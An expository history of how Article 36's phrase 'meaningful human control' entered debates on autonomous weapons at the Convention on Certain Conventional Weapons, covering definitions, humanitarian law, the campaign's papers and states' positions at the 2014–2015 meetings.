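# Meaningful Human Control: How a Campaign Phrase Entered the Diplomacy of Autonomous Weapons

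## Autonomous weapons and the treaty forum that debates them

"Meaningful human control" is a phrase from the diplomacy of autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without a person choosing each one. Article 36, a small British disarmament organisation, proposed it in 2013 to describe the control people should keep over such weapons. Governments, the Red Cross and campaign groups have argued about it ever since, mostly in Geneva, at meetings of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). By the end of November 2026, those meetings had produced no binding rules on autonomous weapons. This section explains which weapons the argument concerns, what the law of war already requires of the people who use them, and how the CCW makes decisions.

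### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, describes how such weapons work in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person switches the system on. Its sensors then measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar reflection, and when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the signature of a type of military vehicle, the weapon applies force. The person who switched it on neither chooses the particular object it hits nor knows exactly when or where it will strike. None of this requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC considers even a landmine that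 goes off underfoot a rudimentary autonomous weapon.

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon in this sense. Its crew may sit on another continent, but one of them watches the video, picks a particular vehicle and releases the missile. A drone that flies itself to the area, or a missile that stays locked on to a target someone has already picked, also falls outside the ICRC's definition, because a person still chose the target.

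Navies have had weapons on the autonomous side of that line for years. One is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that ships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles. The manufacturer's product page, RTX's *Last line of defense*, lists search, detection, threat evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment as functions of this single system. The gun can fire between 3,000 and 4,500 rounds a minute, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*. The case for automating these functions is speed, since a missile may be seconds from the hull. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, describes a system made to respond faster than humans can react.

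The Phalanx has not caused much alarm. In *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW* (2016), Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, writes that this is because crews use such weapons mainly in simple or predictable surroundings, for defence or against objects. He contrasts them with the systems that militaries may soon be able to send on offensive missions in complex, changing places.

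People in the field often sort weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. The usual definitions come from a 2012 report by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, which Boulanin cites. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human *on the loop*, it does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human *out of the loop*, it does both without human input or interaction.

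The Phalanx can fire autonomously or under manual command, as Defense Industry Daily notes, so the same gun can move between categories when someone changes a setting. The loop terms describe how a weapon is used more than what type of weapon it is. They also don't distinguish between good and poor human involvement. An operator is on the loop whether they have two seconds to object or ten minutes. Someone who presses a button whenever a screen prompts them is in the loop but arguably controls little. The word "meaningful" is meant to address the quality of the involvement.

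There was no agreed international definition of autonomous weapons when Boulanin surveyed the debate, and the rival definitions covered very different systems. A US Department of Defense directive of November 2012 counted a weapon as autonomous even if an operator could override it, so a Phalanx firing by itself qualifies. British military doctrine of 2011 reserved the word for systems with a human level of understanding of their situation and called anything that merely followed a set of rules "automated". That definition excluded the Phalanx and, presumably, everything else in service at the time. France and Germany also wanted a line between automated and autonomous, which would have kept existing defensive guns out of the talks, while Sweden thought there was no sharp line between the two. The definition matters because a government that defines the category narrowly enough can support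 strict rules for it without restricting its own arsenal.

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs the use of all weapons, including autonomous ones. Much of the debate concerns three of its rules. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to spare civilians, including verifying the target and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

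All of them require a judgment about particular circumstances, which can change. One of the ICRC's examples is a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to take soldiers to the front. It is a lawful target only while the soldiers are using it. With an ordinary weapon, someone can make that assessment shortly before firing. With an autonomous weapon, the user has to make it at activation, for every strike the weapon might carry out across the whole area and period in which it is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

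JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states disagree over whether the existing rules are adequate or new law is necessary. Russia says the existing rules already govern the technology. Most governments at the 2026 conference answered that the rules' drafters did not have automated targeting decisions in mind.

Another difficulty is that many of these rules regulate "attacks", and legal opinion is divided on whether a weapon that strikes several times after a single activation carries out one attack or several. The ICRC holds that each engagement of a specific person or object is an attack, and that it begins at the moment of activation. The definition matters because Article 36 asked for human control over *individual attacks*, which requires less if a single attack can include many strikes.

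### How the CCW works

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its main text contains only general provisions, and its prohibitions and restrictions are in separate protocols, so states can regulate a new weapon without reopening the rest of the treaty. There are five protocols so far (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. If states ever adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons under the CCW, those rules will most likely be a sixth protocol.

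The parties meet once a year, with a larger Review Conference every fifth year. According to *Meetings and documents*, a page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, they also decide at these meetings whether a group of experts should spend the time until the next one either studying a specific problem or weapon or negotiating a new protocol. Much of the dispute over autonomous weapons has been about which of these tasks to assign. States outside the treaty and non-governmental organisations such as Article 36 may attend as observers. The November 2025 annual meeting shrank from three days to one and dealt mostly with administration and procedure, according to Varella's *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2025).

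For the first few years the parties discussed autonomous weapons in informal meetings of experts. The first, in May 2014, lasted four days and included governments, UN bodies, campaign groups and outside specialists, according to Boulanin and Grip in *Humanitarian arms control*. The instruction was to "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. Boulanin observed that it did not specify what the discussions should lead to.

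The Fifth Review Conference set up the formal Group of Governmental Experts in December 2016, and the group took over in 2017. It is open to every state in the CCW and works under a mandate that the parties have to agree on and renew. In the version that UNODA (2025) published, the group is to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The phrase "without prejudging its nature" allows the group to draft rules while leaving open whether they will be binding.

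CCW states decide by consensus rather than majority vote, so a single objection can block a text. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that any deal among the 128 parties was therefore likely to rest on a low common denominator. The rule applies to a group's mandate and reports as well as to a finished protocol. A state that dislikes a proposal can withhold agreement until the others weaken the wording enough, which is why so much of the history of meaningful human control consists of disputes over single words.

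One advantage of the arrangement is that the United States, Russia, India and Israel all take part in the CCW, so a rule they accepted would cover armed forces that a treaty joined only by willing states would not. Russia has argued, in a working paper that JURIST cites, that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, and that consensus is the framework for doing so. Supporters of a treaty tend to see the consensus requirement as a veto.

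### Precedents inside and outside the CCW

The CCW's fourth protocol is the favourite precedent of those who want to ban some or all autonomous weapons. In 1995 the parties prohibited lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and did so before any army had fielded them. This took only two years, which Boulanin calls a notable exception to how the CCW usually proceeds. The ICRC counts the protocol among the most successful cases of humanitarian disarmament and argues that full compliance was possible because nobody had to give up a weapon already in use.

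Blinding lasers are an imperfect precedent for autonomous weapons. A blinding laser is one kind of device with one purpose, whereas Boulanin describes autonomy as a function that engineers can build into many kinds of weapons and networks, for many missions. That makes it much harder to say what a prohibition would cover. Some autonomous weapons, such as the Phalanx, are also already in use. Still, the laser protocol shows that states can forbid one use of a technology and keep the rest. Lasers used against equipment remained lawful, and the ICRC wants a similar division for autonomous weapons, with a ban on those that target people and limits on the others.

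The CCW's original protocol of 1980 restricted landmines, and a stricter version in 1996 added requirements for fencing and monitoring and limits on how long mines could stay live. Most states still thought this too weak for anti-personnel mines, which are set off by a person, so they went outside the CCW and agreed in 1997 to ban them altogether. Cluster munitions, which scatter smaller bomblets over an area, were also banned outside the CCW, by a separate treaty in 2008. That treaty exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, provided among other things that each one can detect and engage a single target object. The exemption is relevant to autonomy because sensors that find the target made a weapon more acceptable, since they kept it from striking a whole area.

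Negotiating a treaty outside the forum frees the majority from the veto, but objectors can still refuse to join. At the start of 2015 the cluster munitions treaty had 89 parties, but Boulanin and Grip found that these included none of the weapon's main producers and users. The three countries with confirmed use in 2014 (South Sudan, Syria and Ukraine) were not parties either. The mine ban also lacks the great powers, yet the ICRC associates it with a vast decrease in the number of mine victims, so a treaty without them can clearly still be useful. Løvold, who works for the advocacy group Lex International, now thinks that states serious about autonomous weapons will also have to negotiate outside the forum.

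### Timeline, 2012 to November 2026

- November 2012: The US Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomy in weapons, which took "appropriate levels of human judgment" as its standard.
- 2013: Article 36 put forward "meaningful human control", and the CCW's parties took up autonomous weapons as a subject.
- May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016: The CCW held its three informal meetings of experts. During these years researchers began to work out what the phrase might require in practice, and the Red Cross turned attention to the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets.
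- November 2014: Russia told the annual meeting that it doubted the wisdom of continuing the discussion.
- December 2016: The Fifth Review Conference created the formal expert group, which started work the next year.
- 2019: CCW states adopted eleven non-binding Guiding Principles. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, set out elements for a treaty.
- May 2021: The Red Cross called for new binding rules.
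- 2024: The expert group's chair began to circulate a "rolling text", a running draft of what an instrument might contain.
- November 2026: The Seventh Review Conference gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and, as JURIST reported, put off the question of whether it would be binding.

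## How a British NGO coined the phrase, 2012–2014

### "Human control" without the adjective

Campaigners and governments were both talking about "human control" of weapons before Article 36 asked for it to be "meaningful". The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics unconnected to the Red Cross, did so in 2010. Its four founders had met in Sheffield the year before, and in ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) they asked governments to discuss a prohibition on armed autonomous systems. ICRAC then held a workshop in Berlin for a larger group of experts from 20 to 22 September 2010, according to *Arms Control for Robots*, a page by the German peace research foundation Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung. Most participants endorsed what became the Berlin Statement, and 21 people signed it by name.

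The signatories thought it unacceptable for machines to "control, determine, or decide upon" the use of force, and wanted at least one person to be legally accountable for every such decision. The expression "human control" appears only in a note at the end, where they called the loss of such control a nightmare that arms control might help to prevent. They did not say how much human control a particular weapon needs. In the note, they also allowed for exceptions where automation has long been customary and left the exact definitions to treaty negotiators.

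The British government offered the same words as a reassurance. On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". In *Killer Robots* (2013), Laura Boillot of Article 36 quotes the fuller answer from the parliamentary record, in which Astor had just conceded that the results of a fully autonomous system might not be entirely predictable in detail. He did not define "human control". The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) later observed in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that both supporters and opponents of these weapons had used the expression, which suggests that it committed them to little.

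### The call for a ban

The NGO Article 36 is named after the article of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. In March 2012 it called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. In *Ban autonomous armed robots*, Bolton, Nash and Moyes compared such robots with landmines. A mine responds to the pressure of a foot and a robot might respond to a shape on an infrared sensor. In both cases a signal sets off the violence and nobody decides on it at the time. They wanted a "red line at fully autonomous targeting" that would apply to everything from anti-vehicle mines to the most complex systems in development, though they admitted that missile defence might need separate thought. They wrote that machines should not decide to kill or injure and that telling soldiers from civilians is a job for people. The paper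 does not use the phrase "meaningful human control" or explain what people would have to do to avoid crossing that line.

Article 36 has described itself as the first non-governmental organisation to call for a prohibition. That is debatable, since ICRAC proposed one in 2009 and the Berlin signatories asked for one in 2010.

The much larger organisation Human Rights Watch joined the debate in November 2012 with *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report it wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Its main argument was legal. In the extracts that Bobillier reprinted for the Red Cross's online casebook, the two groups argued that fully autonomous weapons could not follow the rules of distinction and proportionality. Fighters in recent wars often wear no uniform and try to blend in with civilians, so soldiers have to recognise them by their conduct, which the two groups doubted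 a machine could interpret.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London on 22 and 23 April 2013, with Article 36 as host and Human Rights Watch as coordinator. In the launch announcement, Human Rights Watch (2013) still used the older vocabulary. Its arms director, Steve Goose, said that a human should always be "in-the-loop" for decisions on the battlefield. Article 36 published a paper at the launch that used different wording.

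### The April 2013 paper

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a five-page paper mostly about British policy, sets Astor's pledge beside a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Systems*. In that note, the ministry imagined an unmanned aircraft that patrols an area, looks for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. If the supervisor then authorised an attack, the ministry reasoned, the law would treat it like an attack by a manned aircraft. The ministry considered it "only a small technical step" from there to letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without consulting a human. It said this would be "entirely legal", provided the system had properly assessed the legal principles and complied with the rules of engagement.

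The ministry expected the testing to be slow and very expensive. It thought that distinction and proportionality would probably require some form of artificial intelligence, which it believed might be available in less than 15 years. But it had said in writing that an attack without human authorisation could be lawful. Two years later, a minister promised that humans would always be in control.

Both statements could be true if "control" means no more than sending the weapon out. Article 36 made this point in *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), the press release that accompanied the paper. Under a very open definition, it said, a person could meet the requirement by ordering the deployment of a system that would then select and attack targets by itself. Article 36 did not accept that as meaningful control. In the paper, it added that nobody expects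 a weapon to operate without a human having set at least some parameters of its mission. The test was therefore useless, since every conceivable weapon would pass it, and the government had to say what more it required.

Article 36 also objected to the ministry's view of the law. The doctrine note describes proportionality as "difficult for a machine to solve", which implies that it has a solution. Article 36 replied that the rule requires a moral judgment, because no formula gives the point at which expected civilian harm becomes excessive. It also argued that the law gets its force from people who could break the rules and choose to follow them, and that nobody would want to field a machine free to make that choice. If this is right, better software would not remove the need for a human. But the request for a definition of "control" doesn't depend on this argument, because even someone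 who expected machines to apply the rules very well one day could want to know what the minister had promised.

The paper then gives three requirements for meaningful human control and notes that there may be others. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a specific object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects there. Second, a human operator has to start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The first requirement is the most demanding for a military. Any weapon with a trigger involves a positive action, and an army can always name a responsible officer, but many operators would struggle to explain why a sensor had picked out one vehicle and not another.

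Article 36 applied all of this to "individual attacks", a phrase it used throughout. It accepted that one attack might include several target objects. If a commander sends a weapon against a column of tanks, a single judgment about the place, the moment and the likely harm can reasonably cover the whole column. In Article 36's view, control would stop being meaningful once a weapon carried out several attacks that each needed timely consideration of the target, the surroundings and the effects. If the same weapon stayed in the air and struck something else the next morning, nobody would have made that judgment for the second strike.

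Without the words "individual attacks", a government could claim to control a weapon, or an entire operation, while leaving each strike to the machine. Article 36 gave a legal reason for the wording a year later: the law of armed conflict applies to individual attacks, and commanders have to make their judgments at that level. It left the question of exactly where one attack ends and the next begins for future discussion. The Red Cross later settled on a smaller unit, the single engagement.

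Britain was invited to define its terms but did not. On 30 May 2013, it told the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva that existing rules were sufficient and that it did not support a ban. In Article 36's *UK out of step with international debate on killer robots* (2013), the organisation's director, Thomas Nash, called this "meaningless and even disingenuous" when parliament and the public had not debated the subject.

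### Which document came first

The documents leave little doubt that the phrase first appeared in Article 36's April 2013 paper, though some later accounts trace it to the papers the organisation wrote for CCW delegates in November 2013 and May 2014. "Meaningful human control" is in the April paper's opening paragraph and its list of demands, and the copy that Boillot posted on the organisation's website is dated 19 April 2013. Nash and his colleague Richard Moyes both use the phrase in the press release of 23 April, and IBTimes UK quotes them in its report on the launch, *Rage Against The Machines*. UNIDIR also cites the April paper when it credits Article 36 with the term.

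The March 2012 call for a ban does not use the phrase, so Article 36 most likely settled on it in the following 13 months. It is harder to establish who thought of it. The April 2013 paper names no author, but a contributor to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, who was one of the concept's early authors, says that Moyes coined it in 2013.

The wording varied somewhat even in that first paper. *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?*, an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, calls the paper's use of the term confusing. The criticism has some merit, because Article 36 mostly wrote of control over individual attacks but in one place wrote of control over "such weapons".

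### Allies take up the phrase

One of the most prominent documents of 2013, the *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013), does not contain the phrase "meaningful human control", though Christof Heyns is often named among the first to adopt the idea. His report to the UN Human Rights Council is dated 9 April, ten days before the date on the web version of Article 36's paper, and discusses human control in terms of who is in or out of "the loop". Heyns pointed out that a supervisor's power to override a robot may mean little when the robot decides in nanoseconds and the supervisor cannot see what the decision rests on, which leaves the supervisor out of the loop in practice. He also asked whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, and thought that if it was, no level of technical performance could make up for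 it. He recommended that states suspend the testing, production and use of these weapons, among other activities, until they had agreed on an international framework.

The concern behind "meaningful" was already in Heyns's report, but the adjective came later. When he presented the report on 30 May 2013, he told the Council that human beings should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", according to The Express Tribune's *UN human rights expert demands freeze on robot weapons* (2013). In a speech in Florence in April 2014, he asked for meaningful control over each decision to launch a potentially deadly attack, wording very close to Article 36's. By June he was planning to set out the elements of "meaningful human control" in his next report to the General Assembly, as ICLA's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems* records. The timing suggests that he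 picked the term up from the campaign, though "meaningful" is too common a word for the May 2013 speech alone to prove it.

Other members of the campaign tried several versions of the phrase. On the eve of the Human Rights Council's debate, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots quoted Peter Asaro of ICRAC on weapons that fire "without meaningful human supervision or control". The campaign's statement to the Council used "meaningful human intervention" (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013). Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* reports that Asaro and Goose urged meaningful human control at a side event that week, but the wording may be Article 36's own. At an event in October, according to the campaign, even Moyes talked about defining "meaningful" or "adequate" human control.

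Human Rights Watch had replaced the language of the loop with the new phrase by 14 November 2013, when it told the CCW's annual meeting that there should always be "meaningful human control over targeting and kill decisions". This wording shared "meaningful" and "control" with the April paper but left out its reference to individual attacks. UNIDIR noticed the same change elsewhere and warned that people who used the phrase needed to say what the control was over. A military could meet a demand for control over a weapon system, over certain of its functions or over each attack without meeting the other two.

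At that meeting, the parties also had to decide whether the CCW would take up the subject at all. France chaired the meeting and had been consulting other states about a mandate for talks in 2014. Human Rights Watch counted 34 governments that had made their first public statements on fully autonomous weapons since May, and wanted five days of talks instead of the three under discussion. On 15 November the parties agreed to hold the informal meeting of May 2014, under a mandate that did not mention human control. Mary Wareham, the Campaign's coordinator, had urged them to treat it as the first step towards a sixth protocol and a ban.

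### The fire button and the sensor-fused shell

Article 36 came to the November meeting with a memorandum for the delegates, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*. In its statement there, Article 36 (2013) encouraged states to focus on how to define meaningful human control over individual attacks, partly so that the debate would not be only about hypothetical future machines. The memorandum does this with two examples.

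A person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, with no other information, is in the loop but does not know what they are shooting at. A human command before every shot is therefore not enough to give meaningful control.

The other example is the sensor-fused munition, a type of weapon already in service. The memorandum names two artillery shells of this type, the German SMArt 155 and the BONUS. Long before any battle, engineers program the shell with a target profile, such as the heat signature of a combat vehicle's engine. Shortly before firing, a commander decides where to place the area that the shell will search. After launch, the commander cannot influence which object the shell hits. Its sensors scan the area, and it strikes the first object they find that matches the profile. If they find none, the shell neutralises itself.

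Any human control must come from what people decide beforehand, which Article 36 identified as the target profile, the search area and the time window.

The profile is a "proxy indicator". The commander wants to destroy an armoured vehicle, but the shell can only detect something that gives off heat the way an armoured vehicle does. Other vehicles with engines also give off heat, and Article 36 wrote that a shell of this kind could potentially identify a tractor, a lorry or a school bus as a valid target and attack it. It did not report a case of this happening. The following year it also complained that neither manufacturers nor governments had published which civilian objects might match the profiles or what tests they had done. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how large the risk is, and a commander who also lacks it can't properly judge the danger to civilians.

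The search area determines which of the possible matches are present. Suppose a commander has watched a stretch of open ground and seen only an armoured column. The shell's inability to tell a tank from a tractor then matters little, because there is no tractor. If the area includes a road that farmers use, the same shell with the same profile becomes far more dangerous.

The time window limits how outdated the commander's knowledge can become. If the shell finishes its search soon after the commander last looked at the area, that knowledge is probably still accurate, but if hours pass, a bus may have driven in. Article 36 thought that with a small, fixed area and a short window, a commander should be expected to know what else the weapon might hit, weigh the risk to civilians, and suspend or cancel the attack if necessary. With this shell, the commander would in practice have to cancel before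 launch.

Even a correctly matched vehicle can be the wrong target, because a heat sensor does not detect how people are using the vehicle at that moment.

The two examples show that taking part in an attack is different from controlling it. The person at the fire button takes part in every shot but controls almost nothing, while the artillery commander, who plays no part in the final selection, may control the attack fairly well if the area is small, the delay is short and someone has explained what the sensors respond to. The phrase therefore never meant simply that a human must approve each target. Moyes still reasoned this way ten years later. In the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he said that missile defence systems select targets by sensor but under effective control. He was more worried about weapons such as the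 Harop, which can fly over an area for a long time looking for something that matches its target profile.

UNIDIR raised practical doubts about limits on space and time. Armed forces have often used weapons in settings they were not designed for, so a restriction to certain surroundings may not hold. An operator might simply reactivate a weapon each time its permitted period ran out. It is also hard to verify that a weapon out of radio contact has stopped operating autonomously.

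In the memorandum, Article 36 asked governments to explain how they kept control over the weapons they already had, and argued that a state unable to do so had no basis for assurances about future ones. It did not say whether sensor-fused munitions pass its test, but it feared that claims about better sensors would gradually persuade militaries to let weapons search wider areas for longer.

### What changed in May 2014

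For the first CCW talks, on 13–16 May 2014, Article 36 revised the memorandum and retitled it *Key areas for debate on autonomous weapons systems*. Much of the text is the same. The most visible change is the opening, where Article 36 now demands that states make meaningful human control over individual attacks an explicit legal requirement.

The revised paper also discusses Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile. Once launched, it searches with radar, compares the returns with a stored target signature, and continues until it finds a match or destroys itself. Users can set it to search only after it reaches a certain point, or to accept targets only inside a designated box. Article 36 quoted research from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, according to which the military found this targeting method unsuitable for Afghanistan. The rules of engagement there required a person to monitor the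 missile until impact, so it gained additional mechanisms for human oversight. This supports Article 36's case because an armed force had itself concluded that the same missile needed more human involvement in one war than in another.

Some small edits tightened the NGO's position. In November it had asked to what extent computer programming could "operate as a form of 'human' control". In May it asked how far programming could "augment or enable" such control, wording that no longer suggests a program could itself be a form of human control. The NGO also warned states against thinking of weapons as making legal judgments, and insisted that responsibility stays with whoever plans or decides on the attack.

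Article 36 became more relaxed about the adjective. It invited states to reaffirm that "meaningful (or sufficient or appropriate) human control" must be exercised over weapons, and listed other terms for the same or similar ideas, including "significant", "proper" and "necessary", as well as "human judgement" and "human involvement" in place of control. The American directive uses "appropriate" and "judgment". The list let a government agree with Article 36 without using its slogan, but a government could now also choose the mildest word and say that it meant the same thing. Article 36 tried to prevent this by stating the principle without relying on one adjective. Control had to be "meaningful not formulaic", and it had to apply to individual attacks.

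The word "meaningful" remains contentious. A 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts "human" and "control" but calls "meaningful" too vague and proposes "mindful" instead.

### An obligation and a ban

Like other campaigners, Article 36 wanted a ban, but it presented the ban as part of a broader "positive obligation" in international law to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. A positive obligation is a duty to do something, so this one would go beyond prohibiting certain weapons and require people to exercise control in every attack, whatever the weapon. The ban follows from this duty because nobody could lawfully use a weapon that doesn't allow the required control.

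This arrangement avoids some of the trouble over definitions. Britain could use its narrow definition of "autonomous" to keep existing weapons such as Brimstone and the Phalanx out of a ban, but a general duty of control would cover them whatever anyone called them. Article 36 (2016) went further and suggested making the absence of the necessary human control part of the working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

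Article 36 thought its argument for new law should persuade Britain however the government read the existing rules. If ministers believed the law already ruled out fully autonomous attacks, they lost nothing by supporting a treaty that said so. If they believed it did not, the gap was itself a reason for a treaty. This is a good argument against a government that says it will never build such weapons, but a state can reject it by holding that existing law forbids some uses and permits others, and that judging case by case is better than a general rule. Britain's statement that existing rules were sufficient is at least consistent with that view.

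Article 36 also expected that a ban would stigmatise the weapons and discourage even states that stayed outside the treaty. The landmine treaty offers some evidence for this effect, and the cluster munitions treaty offers rather less.

Whether the duty produces a ban depends on what counts as control. UNIDIR found two views in 2014. Some people took the phrase to mean that an operator makes every critical decision, including whether to attack a given target, which would exclude weapons that select their own targets. Others thought that humans could exercise enough control through careful design and reliable performance, without anyone approving each attack. On the second view, even the unmanned aircraft in the 2011 doctrine note might be under human control.

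## What states said at the three informal meetings, 2014–2016

Governments first discussed Article 36's phrase as a group at an informal CCW meeting in Geneva in May 2014, and again at informal meetings in April 2015 and April 2016. The first two meetings each produced only a report that the chair wrote on his own responsibility, so any support for human control in it bound no state. At the third, states could also agree on recommendations by consensus, and the recommendations they agreed on used a different phrase.

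Most of the detailed record of what states said comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Its coordinator, Mary Wareham, wrote a long account of each meeting, using delegations' posted statements and campaigners' notes from the room. She wanted a ban and regarded "meaningful human control" as another way of asking for one. Readers can check her summaries against her detailed notes on individual countries, which are sometimes less favourable to the phrase.

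### May 2014: a notion that "could be useful"

The French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel chaired the first meeting, from 13 to 16 May 2014. UN Geneva's *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014) reported a record attendance. Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014) lists 87 countries in one place and 86 in another.

His report mentions the phrase under technical questions, in a summary of the discussion of what autonomy is. "Many interventions", he wrote, had stressed that meaningful human control "could be useful to address the question of autonomy". Article 36's *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014), a statement to the parties six months later, contains the same sentence word for word. Simon-Michel added that other delegations thought the concept needed further study. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament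 programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, also noted this qualification. UNIDIR, which was not part of the campaign, summed up the meeting in much the same way.

Wareham and Reaching Critical Will overstated the agreement when they saw an "emerging consensus" in this. A delegate can find a concept useful for working out what autonomy means without wanting the law to require it. The Arms Control Association quoted Simon-Michel as saying that the meeting had helped to form common understandings "but that questions still remained".

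The phrase appealed to delegations partly because they could discuss it without first agreeing on what autonomous weapons were. Most delegations thought such weapons lay in the future, and France and the United States considered it premature to define them, as SIPRI records. Argentina said that concentrating on meaningful human control was of "paramount importance" because it was so hard to settle the definition and scope of systems that did not exist.

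Wareham called the need for such control the main point of common ground and listed ten of the states that had stressed it: Austria, Croatia, France, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the UK. Her notes on their speeches show a wider range of views. Britain said it was committed to meaningful human control over all weapons. Ireland wanted control to be effective and not just nominal, and Mexico asked for "a significant level" of it. France said that humans should remain the only ones to decide, and that a fully autonomous lethal system would conflict with permanent human control. Germany called human control indispensable but asked what "meaningful human control" was, and thought it might guide the discussion without being a legal principle. Switzerland asked what would count as such control, and the Netherlands asked how international law could recognise it.

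All ten wanted people to stay in control in some sense, but in Wareham's notes, none tied that control to the individual attack, as Article 36 had. In his summary, Michael Biontino, the German ambassador who chaired the technical session, found a widespread understanding that "some sort of human control" should always remain, but no clear definition of it.

Wareham also wrote that only India and the United States seemed hesitant about the idea. India called human control a "vague concept" that needed more discussion, and the United States thought the phrase left out much of what people do when they develop and use a weapon. But her country notes show that Pakistan, one of five states that called for a ban at the 2014 meeting, had doubts too. It called the idea "vague" and said it would not be satisfied with it as an alternative to a prohibition.

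Norway used the phrase to define the weapon, whereas Article 36 had mainly used it to state a duty. Norway described a lethal autonomous weapons system as one that would search for, identify and attack targets with lethal force "without any meaningful human control". If states adopted this definition, banning autonomous weapons would be nearly the same as requiring human control.

The word "any" narrows the definition, however. Norway acknowledged that meaningful human control over some existing weapons was already limited, but it distinguished these from weapons that lacked such control altogether. A weapon under slight but real control would fall outside the definition. States would also still have to agree on what counts as meaningful before they could say which weapons the definition covered.

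### April 2015: who supported the phrase and who did not

Biontino chaired the second meeting, from 13 to 17 April 2015. Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, counted 90 countries there, 76 of them parties to the CCW. The mandate, which UNODA reproduces, was again to "discuss the questions" and leave the report to the chair. Some delegations commented on the draft of Biontino's 27-page report, but the meeting did not adopt it.

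By now the phrase was on the programme. A session on the characteristics of autonomous weapons covered both it and autonomy in the critical functions, and Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers and other documents submitted to the 2015 CCW Meeting* (2015) lists an Austrian paper solely about the concept.

Wareham wrote that 18 of the 32 states that spoke in the opening debate expressed interest in meaningful human control, but she names 19 in her footnote. The extra state is probably Greece, which is missing from both her list of opening speakers and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015). Elsewhere she put the share at two-thirds, but that figure includes states that asked for "effective" or "adequate" control.

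Eighteen is a majority of the 32 speakers but only a fifth of the countries at the meeting. The count also measures interest, which is weaker than support. Switzerland is among the 19 but criticised the phrase the next day, while Poland, which is not among them, turned out to be one of the phrase's clearer defenders.

France was the bluntest critic of the concept of meaningful human control. It called the concept "too vague" in the opening debate and repeated the point on the second day, while acknowledging how many delegations had referred to it. France said that "autonomy" seemed more specific and that predictability might be interesting to examine. By the end of the week, it nonetheless wanted further debate on meaningful human control.

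India had been sceptical in 2014 and now said that "our doubts have deepened". It did not think the concept could stand alone, and found the term's meaning, purpose and implications unclear. A good definition might have satisfied France, but would not necessarily have resolved India's doubts about the term's purpose.

Pakistan said it was "equally confused", but it raised a different concern, asking whether a machine should have the power to take human life at all. Pakistan wanted to prohibit these weapons, and a debate about the right amount of control can easily become a debate about the conditions for using them.

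China acknowledged that the concept had support, but warned the meeting not to assume that states which had not spoken also favoured it. The warning was fair. The CCW decides by consensus, so majority support among the states that spoke proved little. Wareham's own tally shows that only 58 countries had publicly commented on autonomous weapons since 2013, while the CCW had 121 parties.

Switzerland regarded meaningful human control as an ethical issue, not a legal one. It also said that notions such as meaningful, effective, adequate and appropriate have "no meaning by themselves" and that delegations should discuss them in relation to a clearly identified goal. This objection applies as much to the American wording as to Article 36's, and a year later Switzerland proposed an alternative to both.

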